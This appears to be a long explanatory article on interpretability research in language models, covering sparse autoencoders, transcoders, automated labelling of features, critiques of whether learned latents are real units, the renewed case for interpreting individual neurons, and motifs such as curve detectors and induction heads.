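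For example, one latent produced by the method responded mainly to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent was active. The share was 98 per cent where the latent was strongly active and only 25 per cent where it was barely active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way, and the neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix for "the", where a different Arabic latent was active instead.

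### L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that the autoencoder understates how active a feature is even when it has the right direction for it. Suppose that one latent's direction fits an activation perfectly and that its correct value is 1. If the autoencoder gives it the value f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder therefore gives 0.9 instead of 1. Three variants from 2024 avoid this by determining which latents are active separately from how active they are. In the following invented example, the encoder has computed values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for three latents on one token, and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the same latents on a second token.

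| Variant | What it keeps | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Every positive value | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| TopK, k = 2 | The two largest values on each token | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | The four largest values across both tokens | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | Every value above the threshold | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |

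At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). TopK needs no sparsity penalty, because the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. However, that number is the same for every token, no matter how complicated the token's context is.

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens by sharing the budget across a batch. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that their autoencoder used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. A token's latents shouldn't depend on the other tokens in the batch, so after training they switched to a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values kept in each batch.

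JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent from the start. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined it with an L0 penalty in *Jumping Ahead*. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so they had to approximate the missing gradient from values within a narrow window around the threshold. With this method, a researcher can't directly choose how many latents will be active and has to try several penalty strengths to get near a target.

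The newer variants perform fairly similarly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues report that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. BatchTopK also reconstructed activations better on Gemma 2 2B, but in two of three settings, replacing the original activations with its reconstructions worsened the model's predictions more than using JumpReLU's did.

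Reconstruction is an imperfect guide to an autoencoder's quality. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder could assign one latent to every possible activation, reconstructing each perfectly with one active latent while explaining nothing. The number of active latents, k, also matters. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with k set to 20, but 23.4 per cent with k set to 50. Nobody knows the right value of k for a real language model.

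### From 512 neurons to millions of latents

The first dictionaries were small. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP block of a one-layer transformer. Larger dictionaries separated features more finely. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One responded most to letters, one to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not recognize at first.

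*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. A latent was counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent of the next and 65 per cent of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

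A month later, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 and kept the share of dead latents to 7 per cent. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error left by the active ones.

They also tested how much of the model's ability survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Their dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on a common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activation to zero. But zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The dictionary had evidently missed a part of the activation that was important to the model.

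Training at this scale is expensive, so most researchers rely on dictionaries that others have published. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, is among the largest open collections. It contains SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the network, but not how the next block uses it. Suppose one SAE latent before an MLP block stands for Polish surnames, and an experiment on one sentence shows that it helps activate a latent after the block. English surnames might have the same effect, and in another sentence the Polish latent might have none. The connection passes through thousands of neurons, and the input determines which are active.

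A transcoder avoids this by learning to imitate the block itself. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the block's input and tries to produce the block's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with the loss

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of all latent activations)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The direct contribution of a latent in one layer to a latent in a later layer, at the same token, is then

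(activation of the earlier latent) × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

Only the first factor depends on the input. If the decoder direction is (1, 2) and the encoder direction is (0.5, 0.5), the second factor is their dot product, 1.5, for every input. The earlier latent then contributes 3 when its activation is 2, and 0.6 when its activation is 0.4. Researchers can therefore calculate the strength of a connection from the weights, without running the model. The formula leaves out indirect routes, such as those through attention heads, which need a separate calculation.

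The same method can show which words activate a latent in an early layer. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one latent's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. In a blind comparison, the researchers judged 41 of 50 random transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents to be interpretable. That difference is too small to show that transcoders are better, but they don't seem to be worse. But a transcoder can match a block's output without computing it in the same way. This matters when people replace all of a model's MLP blocks with transcoders and trace circuits in the replacement model.

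Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in October 2024, address duplication between layers. Features can persist in the residual stream, so a separate SAE at each layer would find the same ones repeatedly. A crosscoder reads the activations of several layers and produces one shared list of latents. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer, and the training loss sums the reconstruction errors across layers. The lengths of a latent's decoder directions show which layers it is present in.

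A crosscoder can also compare two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. If a latent has a long decoder direction in the fine-tuned model and almost none in the original, it may represent a feature that fine-tuning added. But the L1 penalty can also shrink a latent's direction to zero in one model even when both models have the feature.

### Starting from a named concept

All of these dictionaries are unsupervised, which means researchers collect the latents first and work out their meaning afterwards. Supervised methods start from a concept. The simplest is difference of means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. The result can also set a probe's direction. Suppose two polite requests give the activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two rude ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so the direction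 for politeness is (2, 0). The second number is 0 because its average is the same in both groups, even though it varies within each. Elhage and colleagues mention a version with one word in each group, in which subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a direction for gender.

Difference of means takes only a few lines of code, and it works for concepts that a dictionary has missed. A researcher whose SAE has no latent for refusal can still find a direction for it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on requests the model refuses. But the direction reflects everything that differs between the two groups. If the refused requests were also longer, it would partly measure length, so researchers try to use pairs of examples that differ only in the concept. The method also can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example,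 a researcher would be unlikely to collect base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

Researchers can also combine the approaches by searching a finished dictionary for a named concept. Gao and colleagues prepared 61 yes-or-no tasks, on properties such as sentiment and language, and searched for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. Latents from their dictionaries predicted the answers much better than individual entries of the residual stream did. They note that the test assumes the properties they chose are the kinds of features a model would naturally have.

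### How a latent gets its label

Nobody can read through examples for millions of latents, so language models write most of the labels. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A language model reads passages in which the latent was active, with the strength marked at each token, and proposes a short description.
2. A language model that has only the description reads new passages and predicts the latent's activation at each token.
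3. The software compares the predictions with the real activations, for example by calculating their correlation.

OpenAI researchers developed this method for neurons in 2023. GPT-4 labelled all of the roughly 307,000 MLP neurons in a GPT-2 model, but only 5,203 of the labels accounted for more than half of the variance in their neuron's activation. Bricken and colleagues then used a similar method on SAE latents, and the latents scored higher than the neurons.

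A label can get a high score even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score, although the unit was inactive for most uses of the word. Suppose "stop" occurs 100 times in a text, ten of them after "don't" or "can't". The label correctly predicts all ten activations (100 per cent recall), but only ten of its 100 predictions are right (10 per cent precision). If the test consists of passages that activate the unit and random passages that rarely contain "stop", the score barely reflects the 90 false predictions. Larger dictionaries make this problem worse because their latents are more specific.

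Labels can also be too narrow. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 passages per latent matched the proposed label. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest activations fitted its label, but it also activated more weakly for other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of this latent's activations have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so naming it after its top examples gives a false sense of security. A good label should probably state how strong an activation must be for the label to apply.

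More recent systems treat a label as a hypothesis and test it with experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. The agent runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures and revises it, for up to four rounds. A revised label scored best for about 64 per cent of latents when the agent used GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

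These win rates are less impressive than they look. If four revised labels compete with one original and all five are equally good, a revised label will come first 80 per cent of the time by chance. The individual cases are more persuasive. One latent was originally labelled as responding to expressions of knowledge in technical troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that it responded mainly to informal French, which the original label didn't mention.

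For another latent, the agent never settled on one description. Descriptions based on code and equations, medical research, and a mixture of pharmacology and geometry scored about equally well, and the agent flagged the latent as polysemantic. The latent came from a sparse autoencoder, so splitting activations into latents doesn't always eliminate units with several meanings.

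## Are the isolated features the network's own units?

A latent can have an accurate label without being a unit of the network. Training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding activations from a few latents, and nothing in the loss checks whether the network itself works with the same parts. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore distinguish four properties, each of which needs its own evidence. For a latent labelled "positive sentiment", they would be:

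| Property | What it would mean for this latent | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | It matches a feature the network really has | Comparison with a known list of features, which exists only for artificial data |
| Semantic interpretability | The label predicts when the latent is active | Predictions on new texts, including near misses |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The network uses this quantity in its own processing of sentiment | Interventions that also rule out other routes to the same output |
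| Behavioural utility | A classifier or steering method works well with it | Results on the task, compared with other methods |

A latent can have one of these properties without the others. One project in the survey improved search across languages by removing latents for a text's language from the vector that represents the text. This shows that the latents were useful for search, but not that the language model computes anything with them.

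### Splitting, absorption and missing content

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several latents where a smaller one has a single latent, as with the base64 latent that became three. At most one of the two dictionaries can be a list of the network's basic units. Comparing their reconstruction errors won't show which, because larger dictionaries generally reconstruct better anyway.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network uses the direction (1, 0) to represent that a word begins with S, and (0, 1) to represent that the word is "short". The activation for "short" is then (1, 1). An autoencoder with a latent for each direction would need both latents at a value of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41 rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to produce a "short" latent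 that also encodes the first letter, while the latent for words beginning with S stays inactive on "short". Someone looking at the S latent's top examples might see "snake", "seven" and "sugar" and have no reason to suspect an exception. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

Dictionaries also leave out content, as Gao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 showed. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with a tenth of the compute, or even a hundredth. That estimate covered one SAE in one layer, and tracing a circuit means inserting several. Bushnaq argued that papers hid the problem by reporting loss on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute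 than the last. An SAE that missed half of a model's features might still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

Leo Gao replied that he basically agreed. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said it is hard to find the right way to convert loss to compute, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

Researchers can at least keep the error from distorting an experiment. If they want to change the latent activations from f to f′, they can add only the difference to the original activation:

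x′ = x + W_dec · (f′ − f)

The part of x that the dictionary did not rebuild stays in place, so the measured effect comes from the edit alone. But that part remains unexplained. Some circuit studies include it as an extra, unlabelled node, which at least shows how much of the behaviour depends on it.

### How well do random dictionaries score?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested recovery directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic data whose true directions were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones. They then compared every true direction with the closest latent direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular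 ones.

| Design | Features recovered when all are equally frequent | Features recovered when frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 out of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka (nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) | Almost none | 7–9% |

With varying frequencies, the more realistic setting, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even if most of its dictionary is wrong. The percentages probably don't carry over to language models. The artificial space is more crowded, with a fifth as many active features as dimensions, while the same researchers' SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used between 80 and 320 latents in 2,304 dimensions. Real features are also correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues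 expect to make recovery harder.

On real activations, where nobody knows the true features, they compared trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. One kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, and another kept its encoder frozen at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. If standard tests detect meaningful features, trained SAEs should score much higher on them than all three.

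Trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did little or no better than the baselines on three tests. The interpretability test measured how accurately a language model could use a latent's label to tell passages that activate the latent from random ones. The baselines scored 0.87 and trained SAEs 0.90. When the researchers predicted a concept such as sentiment from the single best latent, the baselines scored 0.69 and trained SAEs 0.72, where guessing would give 0.50. In the editing test, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The baselines scored 0.73 and trained SAEs 0.72.

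Most of these near-ties come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds because its latents could still learn a good deal. For example, adding 0.8 times the starting vector to 0.6 times a real feature at right angles to it gives a direction that satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, compared with a typical similarity of about 0.02 between two random directions in this space. The encoders were also free to learn as usual.

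The fully frozen versions are a fairer test of randomness, and they did worse on most measures. They explained about 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for a trained JumpReLU SAE, and scored about 0.6 on editing. However, a frozen random decoder matched the trained SAE on concept prediction in one setting, where both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 latents, one is likely to correlate with a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that any new design should have to beat their baselines clearly.

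Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random, untrained weights. In several settings, the overall interpretability scores were similar to those for trained transformers. One likely reason is that even an untrained transformer passes each token's embedding along the residual stream, so a latent can respond to a single word and get an accurate label even though the network has learned nothing. High average scores are therefore poor evidence that latents reflect learned computation.

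### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If a latent is a real part of the network, a second SAE trained on the same data should find it too. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, paired their latents one to one, and found that most had no close counterpart.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million activations reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its latents strictly matched a latent in the reference. With 50 million, the share rose to 29 per cent. Using reconstruction error alone to decide when to stop would therefore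 have ended training long before the latents settled.

Defenders of SAEs can reasonably reply to these results that different latents may span the same space. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces that latents span are similar even in different language models. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small subspaces that do reproduce. Two autoencoders may describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, just as two surveyors can describe positions in the same field by north and east or by north-east and south-east. But in such cases the reproducible unit is the plane, so the reply defends the dictionary as a whole while conceding that some of its individual latents are not reproducible units.

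A match between runs doesn't prove that a latent is real either. The L1 penalty that causes absorption is the same in every run, so two autoencoders could easily learn the same wrong "short" latent.

### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid this problem because they are parts of the network by definition, and researchers don't have to train a second network to find them. It is less clear whether individual neurons are interpretable, but in 2026 several groups argued that they are much more interpretable than researchers had assumed.

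Earlier studies often compared SAE latents with the entries of an MLP block's output vector, each of which mixes many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the neurons' own activations instead. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", and looked for the smallest set of units that preserved the choice when all the others were fixed at their average values. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output entries. With a better estimate of each unit's importance, about 200 neurons reproduced the choice almost perfectly, which made the neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits. Smaller circuits are therefore no longer a reason to prefer SAE dictionaries, at least on this grammar task with four sentence templates.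 The result doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has a single meaning.

Each neuron in most current language models computes two weighted sums of its input instead of one, passes one of them through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two signs, or poles, tend to occur on different inputs and add opposite vectors to the residual stream, so researchers often count each pole as a separate unit.

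Using this convention, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder latents are near copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 5.9 to 37.1 per cent of the latents, with larger shares in larger models, but accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all latent activations. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders from different starting weights, copies made up 78 per cent of the latents shared by both runs in the smallest dictionaries and 48 per cent in the largest. In a dictionary of a million latents, only about 22,000 appeared in both runs, close to the layer's total of about 20,000 neuron poles.

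They also measured how similarly the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP block respond to tiny changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the neuron copies alone, and only about 0.05 for all the other latents together. Those other latents improve the reconstruction but reproduce little of the block's computation.

Transcoders do find some features that single neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. In 75.6 per cent of cases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the right phrase, while the best neuron's strongest example almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, while the transcoder combined two to four neurons into latents that responded to red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski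 aren't sure whether the model itself uses such combinations.

### Recursive generalization

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the original case for superposition. Cammarata, who wrote it and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay whose key example was an InceptionV1 circuit that spreads information about cars over dog neurons. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads the car information back out of that combination, so the network was not storing it there. He blames the many confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. When he changed the architecture but kept the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, rather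 than neurons that each responded to several unrelated things.

The essay explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new meanings from the ones it already has. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last meanings would call them unrelated. In the superposition account, by contrast, two features can share a neuron simply because they rarely interfere, so they need not be related in meaning.

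From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues' human rater gave the median neuron in their small transformer an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. Better tools and different models probably explain part of the difference, but Cammarata also uses a looser standard for what counts as one function.

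### Goodfire's measurements and the Anthropic Fellows' tests

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives the claim more exact support. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small blocks and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

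They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's strong activations and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

| Test of the description | Result | Point of comparison |
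|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will activate in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulate its activation token by token when it is strongly active | Recovers 73% of the damage from switching it off | The most damage that could be restored |
| Write text that activates it | Stronger activation than any natural example | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

Random text is an easy comparison, and even Gao and colleagues' overly broad label "stop" would do well against it. The simulation is better evidence because it measures how well the description can stand in for the neuron inside the model, but it covers only strong activations. The written texts show that a description includes something that drives the neuron, but not what else might drive it.

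Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in the Anthropic Fellows programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. They took up three objections that had led researchers away from neurons:

| Objection | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron activates on unrelated inputs | Read its output vector with the Jacobian lens | It added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases |
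| Representations change from layer to layer | Move a neuron's output to another layer | The output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Change neurons until the model gets a fact wrong | This usually took many neurons, but they generally represented concepts related to the fact |

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description based only on the activating text didn't mention the name. This is a good reason to check a neuron's output before calling it polysemantic.

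The figure of 1 per cent still depends on the lens, which reads only concepts that correspond to a single token and mostly gives noise in early layers. If a neuron added "John" and also something that no word expresses, the lens would show only "John". The finding about facts supports the objection more, because single neurons remain readable but the group is the unit that matters for recall. *Zoom In* proposed circuits for much the same reason, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for neuron groups that support recurring behaviours.

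### What counts as one thing

The share of neurons with "one job" depends on two choices: how strong an activation must be to count, and how different two inputs must be to count as two things. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. As an invented example, suppose it activates at a strength of 10 on 20 passages about the Titanic, and at a strength of 1 on 80 passages about the other topics.

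| How one counts | Share due to the Titanic |
|---|---|
| Number of passages | 20% |
| Total strength of activation | 71% |
| Only activations above 5 | 100% |

A rater who accepts "sea travel and technology in the age of steam" as one thing would find a single function in every row. Cammarata acknowledges both choices and says that when he examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think the exact score matters much.

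Latents have the same problem. Most activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent had nothing to do with the bridge, so a neuron shouldn't be rejected for failing a test that this latent would also fail. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same automated test to neurons and transcoder latents. Neurons did about as well on top activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether weak activations matter to the model's computation.

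Goodfire's 2.9 per cent rise in loss suggests that the weak neurons matter little, but a small rise in loss can correspond to a lot of training. In the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. If that held here, a 2.9 per cent rise would be equivalent to training the model with about 56 per cent of its compute. This is only a rough guide, because the law comes from much older models. The damage would still be far less than the GPT-4 dictionary did in a single layer, although zeroing weak neurons is a gentler intervention because it leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

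A critical re-measurement, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), appeared within three weeks. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A complete account of one token in the largest model would have to cover all of those neurons.

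Goodfire had also left one part of its model untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. With that part included, the Goodfire rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. If one ranks all the active neurons together, 12 per cent are enough. These corrections weaken the claim that very few neurons matter, but they don't affect claims about what those neurons mean. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

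Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire's results rest on. The critic argued that interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody expected, so descriptions should also work on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. The descriptions should also predict more than a person could from reading the prompt alone. This is a fair demand, since Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that a neuron's theme could change with the dataset.

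### Evidence that could separate the two views

Counting polysemantic neurons can't show whether a network uses superposition. If two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in a space of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features are at right angles and there is room for each. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. In this case Cammarata would be right that the network isn't short of space, but a dictionary would still describe it better than its neurons do.

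The toy-model experiments can't settle the question either. In their main experiments, Elhage and colleagues used independent features, so the networks couldn't save space by merging related features into a broader one. When some features were correlated, networks short of space sometimes did merge them into a single direction. Real text and images offer many opportunities to merge features this way, and recursive generalization requires such opportunities.

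Comparing saved copies of a model from different stages of training would be a better test. If Cammarata is right, each new meaning a neuron gains should develop from one it already had, as "diy" developed from "iy". If superposition is the main cause, many new meanings should be unrelated to the neuron's earlier ones, and the features that share a neuron should tend to be ones that rarely occur together. Cammarata has followed neurons through training and reports that they do gain related meanings. But it is easy to find a connection between two meanings after the fact, so raters should also judge random pairs of meanings without knowing which pairs came from real neurons.

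Weak activations need a separate test. A model could lose most of its knowledge of rare facts with little effect on its average loss, because each fact seldom comes up. Researchers could set the weak activations to zero and then test the model on rare names or unusual phrases. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that weak activations store information that descriptions of the strong ones miss.

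It may also be possible to test directions without labels. In *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform*, Ferreira da Silva describes a method, developed with Stefan Heimersheim, that pushes a model's activations in a candidate direction and measures the response. It appears to distinguish feature directions from other directions, and they have tried it on the Jacobian lens's directions. The method could compare neurons' output vectors with SAE latents in the same model without anyone having to decide what counts as one thing. Even if neurons clearly did better, the residual stream and the attention heads would still lack an obvious set of units, since single entries there have no special status.

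## How are recurring patterns found across layers?

Whichever units researchers choose, they work out how units in different layers relate mostly by looking for things that recur. Recurrence can mean three things. A feature can persist through the layers, so that a network represents "this text is in French" at layer 10 and still does at layer 15. A small mechanism can appear in several places in one network. A mechanism can also appear in different networks, as the universality claim predicts. Evidence for one kind of recurrence isn't evidence for the others, since a feature could persist through 20 layers of one model and be missing from another model.

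### Curve detectors

In an early test, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) found curve-detecting neurons in four consecutive layers of InceptionV1 and focused on ten in the third of these layers, each with its own preferred orientation. Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 images without seeing how strongly each one activated a particular neuron. The images that activated it strongly reliably showed curves, and those he had labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for about 55 per cent of its total activation. Many of the other images contained faint curves that he had missed.

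The detectors change from layer to layer. In the first two of the four layers, they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but by the third they no longer do. In the fourth, one neuron seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded to two other orientations. Example images showed that it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues say that whether it counts as a curve detector is a judgement call, so the claim that curve detection persists through four layers depends partly on how broadly one defines the term.

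Researchers found curve neurons in every image model they had explored in detail. Many of these neurons also weakly prefer short lines at right angles to the curve, even in models trained on pictures of places instead of objects. This quirk is good evidence for universality because nobody would have gone looking for it. But a search limited to single neurons can miss part of a pattern. The ten curve neurons in InceptionV1 leave gaps between their orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found more curve detectors that fill those gaps.

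### Induction heads

The best-known motif in transformers is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence. Elhage's group found it in two-layer models in 2021. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The two heads produce "Sally" as follows:

1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer gives most of its attention weight to the position just before and copies information from it. The vector at "Sally" now carries a mark that means "the previous token was Aunt".
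2. At the final "Aunt", a head in a later layer compares the current token with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at "Sally" matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The later head copies information from "Sally" into the stream, which raises the logit for "Sally".

The later head is the induction head. It computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at the earlier one, then compares them by taking their dot product. Its learned matrices make this product large when the current token matches the mark. The mark has to be in the stream before the comparison, so the mechanism needs two layers, and one-layer models don't have it. The mechanism doesn't depend on the particular words, so it also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

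Because the weights of large models are hard to analyse directly, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours it must show, prefix matching and copying. The researchers generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and record each head's attention weights. The prefix-matching score is the average weight that a head gives, from each repeated token, to the token that followed the same token earlier. The copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with all the other logits it raises.

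A model that sees "New" could predict "York" from memory. Random tokens remove such effects of ordinary word statistics, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains. In the second copy of the sequence, a head that spread its weight evenly would give the right position between 2 and 4 per cent of that weight. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3 per cent of the heads in Llama 3 8B score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. The scores are continuous, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on the threshold chosen.

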